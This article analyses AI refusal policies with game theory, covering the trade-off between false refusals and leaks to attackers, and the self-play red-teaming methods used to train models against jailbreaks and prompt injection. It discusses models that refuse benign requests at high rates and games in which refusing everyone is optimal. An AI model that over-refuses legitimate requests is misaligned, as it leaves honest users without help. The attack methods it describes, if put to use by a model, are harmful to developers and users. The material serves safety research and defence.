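# Game models of AI refusal policies: false refusals, leakage to attackers and unverifiable claims

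## Refusal as a game between a developer, honest users and attackers

Companies that deploy large language models train them to refuse some requests. A refusal policy is the developer's rule for which requests the model answers, answers in part or refuses. The rule may be probabilistic, so the same request is sometimes answered and sometimes refused. People who want harmful help learn what the model refuses and adapt their requests. Researchers have begun to analyse this contest with game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

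*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes two prompts given to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The first asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and the model declined. In the second, the user said they suspected a coworker of planning to do this, and asked what the coworker might do and how to catch it. The model approved of thinking ahead and listed likely tactics, such as undermining someone in front of others, with examples of how they might sound. The difficulty is that someone who wants to upset a coworker can send the second prompt and get much the same list that the first one asked for.

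The second prompt is a dual-use request, meaning that its answer can help both honest users and attackers. Office spite does little harm, but similar requests arise in fields where the harm could be greater. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples, because a general answer to a benign question in these fields may be harmless while a fully detailed one may be dangerous. If the model can only answer or refuse, the people who write its policy must either adopt a blanket rule, such as refusing all virology questions, or risk letting dangerous information through.

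### Players, moves and information

The game has up to three kinds of player. The developer writes the refusal policy and wants the model to be useful without doing damage. Honest users put the model's answers to legitimate use, while attackers use them to do harm and may send a jailbreak, an input designed to obtain help that the policy should refuse. The game treats the language model as carrying out the policy, with no aims of its own.

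The word "defender" refers to different parties in different papers. For Mattsson and colleagues, the defender is the honest user, who has to protect herself against the attacker while the AI gives advice that both can read. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the language model. An attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a separate reward model scores the pair.

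The attacker knows the purpose of the conversation, and the developer does not. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, represent this purpose as a hidden type. Each conversation has a benign or malicious objective, which the user knows but which is hidden from the defending model. The same sequence of prompts can come from either kind of user. A refusal policy can therefore depend on the prompts and anything else the developer can observe, but not on the purpose itself.

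One way to handle this ignorance is with probabilities. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (2025) models benign users, malicious users and defenders as players in a Bayesian game, who start with prior probabilities about who is who and revise them as information comes in. La Malfa and colleagues use no prior in their main analysis. Their safety guarantee has to hold for every malicious objective, however unlikely, and they score helpfulness in the worst case too. With probabilities, a developer can accept a little leakage in return for a lot of usefulness if it can estimate how many of its users are attackers. A worst-case guarantee needs no such estimate, but the developer cannot give a real danger less weight because it is rare.

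The models also differ in who moves first. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) makes the defending model the leader, which commits to a safety policy, and the attacker the follower, who observes and responds. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the user leads by writing a prompt and the language model follows with a reply. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also has the attacker choose a prompt first and the defender answer after seeing it.

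These descriptions are consistent if we separate writing the rule from applying it. Within a conversation, the user sends a prompt and then the model replies. But the reply follows a policy that the developer set before the conversation began, and an attacker can test that policy with trial prompts before sending the real request. So when the question is which policy to adopt, the developer moves first, the users read the policy or discover it by trial, and the model's reply is not a separate decision.

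A refusal policy can fail through false refusals or leakage. A false refusal, or over-refusal, occurs when the model refuses an honest user's request that it should have answered. Leakage occurs when attackers get harmful help despite the policy. Wen and colleagues train an attacking and a defending model against each other and penalise the defender for both errors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a benign prompt gets no answer, whether a filter stopped it or the model declined, since the difference does not matter to the user. On its test set, the model refused 8 of 100 benign prompts without any added safeguard and 39 with an extra instruction that primed it to refuse. The rates may be quite different in ordinary traffic.

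### Zero-sum games, minimax and commitment

A player's best response is the action that serves that player best, given what the others do. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when every player is playing a best response, so that nobody can gain by changing course alone. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes the Nash equilibrium as the standard solution when two sides move simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice.

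In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Liu and colleagues use such a game, in which a reward model scores each prompt and reply between −1 and 1, and the defending model is rewarded for raising the score and the attacker for lowering it. Either player can look for a minimax policy, which is one with the smallest worst-case loss. For example, a police force may have one checkpoint team for two roads to an airport that are equally useful to an attacker. If the team always guards the same road, the attacker can take the other and get through every time. The minimax policy is to choose the road by a fair coin toss each morning, so that the attacker gets through half the time on either road.

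In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader may commit to a random strategy, in which case the follower learns the probabilities but not the outcome. Korzhyk and colleagues report that police at Los Angeles airport placed checkpoints and dog teams with software built on this model, and that the US Federal Air Marshals Service had a similar program for assigning marshals to flights. They also give a practical reason to prefer the Stackelberg model. A follower who can see the leader's strategy doesn't need to know the leader's aims, whereas in a simultaneous game each side has to work out what the other wants. The leader still has to know what the follower wants. The claim about the follower is plausible for language models, because an attacker who can probe a deployed model doesn't need to know how its developer values different outcomes.

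In a zero-sum game the minimax and Stackelberg solutions coincide, because the follower's best response to any commitment is also the worst one for the leader. The leader's best commitment is therefore the one with the best worst case, which is the minimax policy. The checkpoint team loses nothing if the attacker finds out about the coin. The minimax theorem extends the agreement to Nash equilibrium. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with random strategies allowed, each side can secure the same result whether it commits first or second.

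The agreement can fail outside zero-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example, in which each cell shows the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower move simultaneously, the leader plays a, because it gives her one more than b whatever the follower does. The follower then prefers c, so she gets 1. Suppose instead that she commits in advance to playing a and b with equal probability. The follower now expects 0.5 from either c or d. By convention he breaks the tie in her favour and plays d, so she averages 2.5. Even without that convention, she could make him prefer d by playing b slightly more often. She gains because she has committed to playing b half the time, which she would never do if she took the follower's choice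 as fixed.

Refusal is not a zero-sum game as it stands. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the aims of attackers and defenders are seldom exact opposites, since an attacker also cares about things like the resources an attack requires. An attacker also has no obvious interest in whether a language model turns honest users away, while the developer cares a good deal. That difference alone does not break the equivalence between the minimax and Stackelberg solutions. If the developer's losses from attacks and from false refusals simply add up, and the attacker's choice of prompt does not affect how many honest users a policy turns away, then false refusals add a fixed amount to the developer's loss under each policy. The attacker's best response to each policy is unchanged, so the two solutions still agree. They can differ when attackers want something other than what the developer fears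 most, for example when a fraudster prefers a small, profitable theft to a disaster that earns nothing.

Mattsson and colleagues assume a zero-sum conflict between attacker and honest user so that they can define helpfulness and harmfulness precisely enough to prove theorems. They say they do not believe that most real conflicts are zero-sum.

### The break-even rule

The developer's problem is simpler if users do not adapt, because only the developer makes a decision. Suppose many people send the same dual-use request and the developer cannot tell them apart. A share p are attackers and the rest, 1 − p, are honest. Answering an honest user produces a benefit v, answering an attacker does harm H in the same units, and refusing produces neither.

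| | Honest user (share 1 − p) | Attacker (share p) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | gain of v | harm of H: leakage |
| Model refuses | v forgone: false refusal | no harm |

Answering yields (1 − p)v − pH per request on average, and refusing yields zero. The developer should answer when

(1 − p)v > pH.

Collecting the terms in p on one side turns this into v > p(v + H), or

p < v/(v + H).

The right-hand side is the break-even share of attackers. The developer does better to answer everyone if the actual share is lower, and to refuse everyone if it is higher. Equivalently, answering everyone is better when there are fewer than v/H attackers per honest user.

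Randomising gains the developer nothing here. If the model refuses with probability q, the expected loss per request is q(1 − p)v + (1 − q)pH. This is linear in q, so the loss is lowest at either q = 0 (always answering) or q = 1 (always refusing). Randomising helped at the checkpoint because the attacker chose his road in response to what the police did, whereas the mix of honest users and attackers here stays the same whatever the developer does.

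An invented example illustrates the rule. A model receives 1,000 identical dual-use requests, 980 from honest users and 20 from attackers. An answer to an honest user is worth v = 1, and an answer leaked to an attacker does harm H = 100. If the model refuses every request, honest users lose 980 and nothing leaks. If it answers every request, honest users lose nothing and attackers do harm of 20 × 100 = 2,000. Refusing every request is therefore better by 1,020. The break-even share of attackers is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, just under 1 per cent, and here they make up 2 per cent. With nine attackers in the 1,000, the developer should answer, because the harm of 900 is less than the 991 honest users would lose from refusal. With ten, it should refuse, because the harm of 1,000 exceeds the loss of 990.

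On these made-up figures, the better policy turns away 49 honest users for every attacker it stops. All 980 are false refusals, because the developer would have answered these users had it known they were honest. These errors happen because the developer can't tell honest users from attackers. If it could, it would lose nothing. Which policy is better also depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If H were 48 instead of 100, the same 20 attackers would do harm of 960, and answering everyone would become the better policy.

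H is the harm that the answer adds, which may be much smaller than the harm that the attacker intends. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, lists considerations relevant to H, including the probability that any harm follows, its severity, the number of people affected, and whether the information is freely available anyway. If an attacker could find the same text with a web search, H is small even if the intended crime is terrible. This also lowers v, since an honest user could run the same search.

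Picturing a crowd behind a single message resembles an exercise that Anthropic recommends to Claude, which is to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because so many people write to Claude, the company regards Claude's replies as policies more than as individual choices. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the harm they could do is low or the benefit to everyone else is high.

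Anthropic gives no break-even formula for these judgements, but the rule above shows what they imply. To refuse when one user in 1,000 is an attacker, a developer must judge the harm H of a leaked answer to be more than 999 times the value v of an honest user's answer. At one attacker in a million, the ratio must exceed 999,999. To answer a crowd made up mostly of attackers, the developer must judge v to be greater than H. Anthropic also tells its model never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. The term (1 − p)v is the reason, because refusing loses some value whenever the crowd includes an honest user.

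The factors in the rule also appear in more specialised guidance. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) has reviewers rate a request on its offensive risk, its defensive benefit, how often legitimate users would make it, its technical complexity and its contribution to an offensive action. Offensive risk roughly corresponds to H, and defensive benefit to v. To estimate p, however, a developer needs to know how often attackers make the request as well as how often legitimate users do, because a request that is common among honest users can still come mostly from attackers.

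A partial answer adds a third row to the table, with less benefit and less harm than a full answer. Suppose, still as an illustration, that a general reply without the details is worth 0.6 to each honest user and adds harm of 10 for each attacker. Compared with a full answer, honest users lose 980 × 0.4 = 392. Attackers do harm of 200, so the total loss is 592, which is less than the 980 from refusing everyone or the 2,000 from answering everyone. This improvement depends on leaving out the details reducing the harm by a larger share than the usefulness. Mattsson and colleagues prove that for some kinds of game, no public advice can give honest users all the help they need while keeping it from attackers.

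The rule leaves three questions open. One is how much weight to give a false refusal. If the illustration had valued each answer to an honest user at 3, refusing everyone would have lost 2,940 in value, and stopping the same 20 attackers would not have justified that loss. Refused questions have no market price, so the developer has to find the figure another way.

The share p stays fixed only while attackers keep sending the same kinds of requests. A developer might sort requests by wording and answer the kind that attackers rarely use. But attackers can switch to that wording, as they could with the coworker prompts, and p then rises for the requests that the developer chose to answer because p was low.

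Finally, honest users might lower p by saying why they ask. The user who feared a hostile coworker gave that reason. An attacker can type the same sentence just as easily, so game theorists would call it cheap talk, and it is unclear how much weight a refusal policy should give it.

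## Games that count only harm, and why refusing everyone wins them

A developer who leaves honest users out of the break-even calculation in effect sets v, the value of answering them, to zero. The break-even share of attackers, v/(v + H), is then also zero, so the developer should refuse everyone even if only one user in a million is an attacker. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, counting only harm gives a loss of 2,000 for answering everyone, 200 for the partial answer and zero for refusing everyone, even though refusing everyone leaves 980 honest users without help.

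Researchers have proved safety guarantees for language models using games in which a model that refuses everything is optimal. Although no developer could sell such a model, it fully satisfies those guarantees.

### The Self-RedTeam theorem

Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-RedTeam, after red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It uses self-play, in which one language model acts as both attacker and defender, and the two roles improve against each other during training. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt from a dataset, and the defender replies to the rewritten prompt. A separate model scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, and the other role does not see this reasoning.

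The guarantee, Theorem 1 of the paper, applies to an idealised version of this game. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality. According to the theorem, if the two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe, including prompts the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could then hold the score at −1 by sending that prompt every time. The attacker plays a best response at equilibrium, so the score must already be −1. But the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing everything, since a refusal scores 0 whatever the attacker sends. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

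The last step assumes that a bare refusal scores zero on every prompt. Liu and colleagues state this assumption openly and consider it realistic because the reward models used in safety training usually rate both harmlessness and helpfulness, so a safe but useless reply scores in the middle. Without the assumption, the defender might have nothing better to switch to. In effect, the theorem shows that the equilibrium defender does at least as well as a model that always refuses. On this scale, any reply that scores at least as well as a refusal is safe.

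The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models usually draw their replies at random. With random replies, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose a model answers a dual-use request helpfully 60 per cent of the time, scoring 1, and harmfully the other 40 per cent, scoring −1. The average is 0.2. An attacker who can hold the score to zero with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so a Nash equilibrium can include this behaviour despite the harmful answers.

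Wen and colleagues close this gap in MAGIC, their training method, by using subgame-perfect equilibrium. This requires the defender to play a best response to each prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. In the illustration, the defender would have to give the helpful answer every time, because 1 is better than 0.2.

Their theorem assumes that every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least zero, and that unsafe replies score below zero. If the defender gave an unsafe reply with any positive probability, it could do better by moving that probability to the safe reply, so at equilibrium it never gives an unsafe reply. This reasoning does not involve the attacker's reward, so it holds even if the game is not zero-sum. But both theorems define safety by the score, so a harmful reply that the judge scores as harmless counts as safe.

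### Why always refusing is optimal

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues prove that always refusing is optimal in a game scored only on conversations with attackers. The defender's payoff is −1 if the conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Their Proposition 6.1 assumes that a model which refuses at every turn never causes harm, so it gets 0 against every attacker. Since 0 is the highest possible payoff, no policy can do better, and always refusing is a minimax policy. It also forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker strategy, because nothing the attacker does can change the result. The paper's game runs over several turns, but the same argument applies to a single turn.

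A model that refused every attacker and helped every honest user would also score zero, so always refusing is not the only optimal policy. But the game scores that model no higher than one that refuses everyone.

It might seem that Self-RedTeam avoids the problem, because good answers in its game score more than refusals. An earlier paper that Proposition 6.1 extends shows that this is not enough. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, consider an attacker who sends only malicious prompts, on which the best safe reply scores zero. A defender who refuses everything has no reason to change, because it never receives a prompt on which help would earn anything. The attacker has no reason to change either, because a refusal scores zero on every prompt. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, although this defender would also refuse to give someone a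 recipe for soup. (The paper's full argument considers attackers close to a reference attack strategy and shows that small changes in the attacker change the defender's payoff only slightly.)

The same paper describes an "oracle" defender, which gives the best safe reply to every prompt. The attacker's best strategy against this defender is also to send only malicious prompts, since any benign prompt would let the defender score above zero. Both equilibria therefore give the defender a reward of zero, and both satisfy Theorem 1. Someone who saw only the equilibrium rewards could not tell which defender training had produced.

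Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out always refusing in this version of the game. The defender has to give its best reply to a benign prompt even if nobody sends one, and a helpful answer scores higher than a refusal. But this works only because the reward counts helpfulness. If every safe reply scores the same, as in Proposition 6.1, then refusing is a best response to every prompt, so subgame perfection doesn't rule out always refusing.

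### How training penalises false refusals

The people who build these systems know about the problem and train on a different reward from the one in the theorems. In Liu and colleagues' version, the defender gains s points for a harmless reply and loses s for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses f for the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the total.

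| | Harmless answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | s − f | s + f | −s − f |
| Benign prompt | s + f | s − f | −s + f |

Always refusing is no longer an equilibrium under this reward if the attacker can send benign prompts. The attacker would send only benign prompts, limiting the defender's reward to s − f, and the defender could then gain 2f by answering them.

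The training data also include a steady supply of benign prompts. Liu and colleagues use 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. When the attacker rewrites a benign seed, it tries to make the request look suspicious. It earns a separate reward for preserving the seed's intent, so it cannot simply turn every benign seed into a harmful request. Wen and colleagues use 15,000 prompts of each kind and almost the same reward. Their judge counts replies that it labels "controversial" as harmful, which encourages caution, and the penalty for false refusals works against that caution.

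Liu and colleagues argue that their theorem still holds with these additions because the extra rewards can be treated as limits on which policies the players may use. One such limit is that the defender must not refuse benign queries. The argument is not quite right, because the proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which this limit forbids. The proof can be repaired by having the defender switch instead to refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones safely. But the repair assumes that every prompt labelled benign has a safe answer, which may be false for dual-use requests.

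A wider problem is that the labels apply to prompts, not to the people who send them. A judge that sees only the text has to give the question about a hostile coworker the same label whoever sends it. If it labels the question benign, the defender loses points for refusing it, even when a spiteful employee is asking. A model trained on this reward can learn to recognise disguised requests, but it cannot learn which of two people sending identical text is the attacker.

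*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) drops the zero-sum structure. Its method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The defender should comply with benign requests and "deflect" harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject instead of a bare refusal. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither compliance nor a good deflection. The researchers consider this too easy and expect it to produce a weak defender, so they instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or deflects benign ones. The attacker then does best by making each kind of request look like the other.

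AdvGame and Self-RedTeam reward their attackers for causing false refusals, which real attackers don't seek. This makes the attackers less realistic, but it gives the defender practice with benign prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

### What happened to false refusals in the experiments

Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Paulus and colleagues trained one model from each family. La Malfa and colleagues, in *Reflections and Fragments*, trained three larger models on multi-turn conversations. All three groups tested their models on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and benign prompts. The table gives results for seven models before and after training, in per cent. In the first five rows, the benign prompts are worded in a way that makes them look harmful.

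| Method | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 0.8 → 2.1 |
| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 0.8 → 3.1 |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 1.6 → 6.4 |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 8.5 | 0.0 → 5.6 |
| AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 → 6.4 | 1.2 → 30.1 |
| Multi-turn self-play | Qwen3.6-35B | 15.4 → 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
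| Multi-turn self-play | Gemma4-26B | 42.1 → 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 |

Rows from different papers are not directly comparable, because the attacks and judges differ. Even the untrained Qwen2.5-7B has a different attack success rate in the first two papers. But in every row, fewer attacks succeeded after training and the model refused more benign prompts, sometimes many more. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance from AdvGame as slight, which is fair for Qwen, but their Llama model went from refusing about one in 80 of these benign prompts to almost one in three.

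That exchange is worthwhile only if enough users are attackers. Suppose the Llama rates held for the 1,000 invented requests, with v = 1 and H = 100. With 20 attackers, the 980 honest users would lose 283 in value to the extra refusals, which would prevent 1,044 in harm. With five attackers, the loss would be 288 and the harm prevented only 261, so the developer would do better to keep the untrained model.

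The false refusals in the table may also overstate how much ordinary users are affected, since few of them write requests that resemble jailbreaks. XSTest, another benchmark, has 250 plainly worded benign questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. Self-RedTeam slightly reduced false refusals on these questions in all four models that started with their normal safety training. AdvGame raised them by about one percentage point on Qwen and lowered them by almost four on Llama.

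Liu and colleagues also isolated the effect of the adapting attacker. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B by self-play and another against a fixed set of attacks, and gave both the same additional fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers. The WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time against the self-play copy and 50.5 per cent of the time against the other. The self-play copy refused 3.1 per cent of the benign prompts, and the other refused 1.2 per cent. The adapting attacker made the model considerably harder to jailbreak, but it also added about two false refusals per hundred of these benign prompts.

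Penalising false refusals does not always prevent them. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by self-play with a reward that penalised false refusals. When they left out the private reasoning step, the model answered only 52.8 per cent of the suspicious-looking benign prompts. The full method, which includes that step and additional fine-tuning, raised this to 93.6 per cent.

Latent adversarial training, an earlier technique outside this family for making models robust, came much closer to refusing everyone. Liu and colleagues compared their models with ones trained this way. The technique almost eliminated harmful replies, but it cut the share of XSTest's benign questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 92.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, or one question out of 250. A researcher who measured only attack success would have ranked this model near the top.

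The change to a non-zero-sum game seems to explain only part of AdvGame's advantage in safety. Paulus and colleagues tested an intermediate version that differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in using separate models and non-zero-sum rewards. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 16.8 per cent of the time against Self-RedTeam, 14.9 per cent against the intermediate version and 4.7 per cent against the full method. On WildJailbreak, the intermediate version accounted for more than half of the improvement, with attack success falling from 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam to 22.3 per cent for the intermediate version and 8.5 per cent for the full method. Much of the rest appears to come from the judge, which in the full method picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. Switching back to separate scores raised attack success on HarmBench from 4.7 to 14.1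 per cent.

Wen and colleagues compare MAGIC with the original models, with Self-RedTeam and with two defences that operate while the model answers. They report that MAGIC resists more attacks without making the model less helpful.

### GPT-Red and prompt injection

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, and had used its weaker predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2. The paper calls GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model to date against prompt injection, but adds that robustness is far from solved.

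In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. GPT-Red also looks for jailbreaks, but much of its training concerns instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or a file. The attacker may alter one such item, and the defending model then continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if it causes a specified failure, such as the release of private data. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes the user's task.

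The reward for completing the task makes always refusing a suboptimal strategy, as the penalty for false refusals does in Self-RedTeam. A defender that stopped work whenever it read outside material would resist every attack but fail at its tasks.

Both errors are easier to avoid with prompt injection than with a dual-use request. When hidden instructions come from a web page, the model can ignore them and still do what the user asked, without having to work out whether the user is an attacker. With a dual-use request, the same text can serve a legitimate task or a harmful one, so the model cannot help with one and refuse the other. Success against prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that self-play can reduce leakage from dual-use requests without causing more false refusals.

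### Why the trained models are not known to be at equilibrium

The theorems describe what a defender would do at equilibrium, but training may never reach it. Liu and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee convergence. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so they freeze one model while training the other, and then swap. Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a single equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the reply to each prompt can be adjusted independently. In a real neural network, changing one reply usually changes many others.

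Showing that a defender is at equilibrium would require showing that no attacker could do better against it, but training tests the defender only against the attacker it trained with. Liu and colleagues report that almost all of the defender's replies to its own attacker became harmless during training. Yet the five finished models gave harmful replies to between 21 and 54 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. By the logic of Theorem 1, a single prompt that reliably produces an unsafe reply shows that a defender is not at equilibrium, provided that the judge used in training would also classify the reply as unsafe.

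Attacks that adapt to the model give the same result. PAIR is an automated attack that keeps revising a prompt in response to the model's replies. Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. AdvGame cut it more on Qwen2.5-7B, from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent, in tests by Paulus and colleagues. But when the AdvGame attacker had ten attempts at each harmful request, it still succeeded on 11.3 per cent of requests against the defender it had trained with.

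Self-RedTeam has an additional problem because the same model plays both roles. Theorem 1 assumes two players who can change their strategies independently. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues point out that when the roles share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, any update to the defender also changes the attacker. For a small update of size η in the direction that most improves the defence, the attacker's objective J_A changes by approximately

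η⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩,

where J_D is the defender's objective and the brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. This is zero only if the directions of improvement for the two roles are at right angles. Otherwise each defensive step also strengthens or weakens the attacks. The paper argues that the model tends to become consistent with itself in this way, and stops searching for the prompts that would do it most damage. Paulus and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a shared model may learn to refuse to write attacks at all.

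*The Attacker in the Mirror* proposes a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on for each role. La Malfa and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Attackers trained this way had success rates about 10 per cent higher than Self-RedTeam's when the two methods played each other, and about 15 per cent higher against the same untrained model. Self-RedTeam's attackers had evidently missed some effective attacks, so its defenders had not trained against the strongest available opponent.

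The paper also reports that its defenders became safer while keeping their ability to reason and follow instructions. A model with these abilities could still have a high rate of false refusals. For example, it could solve mathematics problems as well as before and still refuse every question about viruses.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) is an older example of the same weakness in self-play. It trained new opponents specifically to beat simulated robots that had learned zero-sum games by self-play and appeared to play them well. The new opponents won by confusing the robots, though they were not strong players in general. Because a new opponent could lower the robots' win rate, the robots and their original training partners could not have been at a global Nash equilibrium. At best they had reached a local one, in which neither side could gain from a small change.

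## How the models put a price on a false refusal

Refusing everyone is no longer the best policy once the developer's objective includes the honest users it turns away. The developer then has to decide how many false refusals it would accept to prevent one leak. Some models include this number explicitly. Others limit one of the two errors, which implies a number.

### Three ways to write the objective

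Let F be the expected number of false refusals under a policy and L the expected number of leaks. As in the break-even rule, v is the value of an answer to an honest user and H the harm of an answer to an attacker. The most direct objective is a weighted sum of the two errors:

minimise vF + HL.

The best policy depends only on the ratio H/v, because doubling both weights leaves it unchanged. This ratio is the number of honest answers the developer would give up to prevent one leak. In the invented example, where v = 1 and H = 100, a false refusal counts one hundredth as much as a leak.

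A developer can instead cap leakage and look for the most helpful policy within the cap:

minimise F subject to L ≤ L_max.

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues propose a strict version of this, with a cap of zero. They look for the defender that is most helpful to benign users in the worst case, among those that never let an attack succeed. Always refusing meets the cap but scores zero for helpfulness, so any useful defender that never leaks is better. They prove that such a defender exists under certain assumptions.

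The remaining option is to cap false refusals and minimise leakage:

minimise L subject to F ≤ F_max.

Setting a limit on false refusals suits a company that knows how many refusals its customers will tolerate but cannot quantify the harm from a leak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set the thresholds of Anthropic's safety filters this way. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most test jailbreaks while raising the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They also set limits of 5 per cent for single-turn WildChat prompts and for OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

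### Four settings of one filter

To compare these objectives, suppose the 1,000 requests in the invented example ask for the same thing but differ in wording, so a filter can pick out some of the attackers. There are still 980 honest users and 20 attackers, and the attackers do not adapt to the filter. The developer can run the filter at one of four settings, use no filter, or refuse everyone.

| Honest users refused | Attackers caught | False refusals | Leaks | Total cost | Extra false refusals per leak prevented, compared with the row above |
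|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | – |
| 1% | 60% | 9.8 | 8 | 810 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 90% | 49 | 2 | 249 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 97% | 196 | 0.6 | 256 | 105 |
| 40% | 99% | 392 | 0.2 | 412 | 490 |
| 100% | 100% | 980 | 0 | 980 | 2,940 |

The 5 per cent setting has the lowest total loss, about a quarter of the loss from refusing everyone. The filter catches the most obvious attackers first, so it can prevent the first leaks while refusing few honest users. Preventing each further leak means refusing more honest users than preventing the one before.

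Moving from the 5 per cent setting to the 20 per cent setting adds 147 false refusals and prevents 1.4 leaks, or 105 false refusals per leak prevented. If a leak is as bad as 100 false refusals, the move does slightly more harm than good. A developer who chooses the 20 per cent setting over the 5 per cent setting must therefore consider a leak at least as bad as 105 false refusals. If the developer also declines to move to the 40 per cent setting, it must consider a leak no worse than 490 false refusals.

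A small error in the developer's estimate of H matters little. If H were 110 instead of 100, the 20 per cent setting would become better than the 5 per cent setting, but only by 7, with a loss of 262 instead of 269. A tenfold error is much more serious. If H were 1,000, the loss would be 2,049 at the 5 per cent setting and 592 at the 40 per cent setting.

### Why every cap implies a price

A developer could instead cap leaks at one per 1,000 requests without putting a value on harm. Of the settings that meet this cap, the 20 per cent setting refuses the fewest honest users, so the developer would choose it. It would make the same choice with an exchange rate between 105 and 490 honest answers per leak. Similarly, a 5 per cent cap on false refusals leads to the 5 per cent setting, which a developer would also choose if it valued a leak at between 6.5 and 105 honest answers.

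The range narrows to a single number if the developer can mix settings at random. Suppose it applies the 20 per cent setting to five requests in seven and the 5 per cent setting to the rest. It then leaks exactly one answer per 1,000 requests and refuses 154 honest users instead of 196. Loosening the cap slightly, by an amount ε, would save 105ε false refusals. Economists call this rate a shadow price. If μ stands for the shadow price, the developer's problem is equivalent to

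minimise F + μ(L − L_max), with μ = 105.

This is again a weighted sum, with μ in place of H/v. If the developer can mix settings, there is such a μ for every cap that some policy can meet. If the cap has no effect, μ is zero. For example, a developer who allowed 25 leaks could meet the cap without a filter, which would imply that preventing further leaks is worth nothing. With a cap of zero leaks, the developer has to refuse everyone, which implies that preventing one leak is worth at least 2,940 honest answers.

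Without mixing, a developer who caps leaks can make a choice that no value placed on a leak would justify. Suppose the filter had another setting, which refused 15 per cent of honest users and caught 91 per cent of attackers, for 147 false refusals and 1.8 leaks. A developer with a cap of 1.9 leaks would choose it. But the developer would have to value a leak at 490 or more answers to honest users to prefer this setting to the 5 per cent one, and at 41 or fewer to prefer it to the 20 per cent one.

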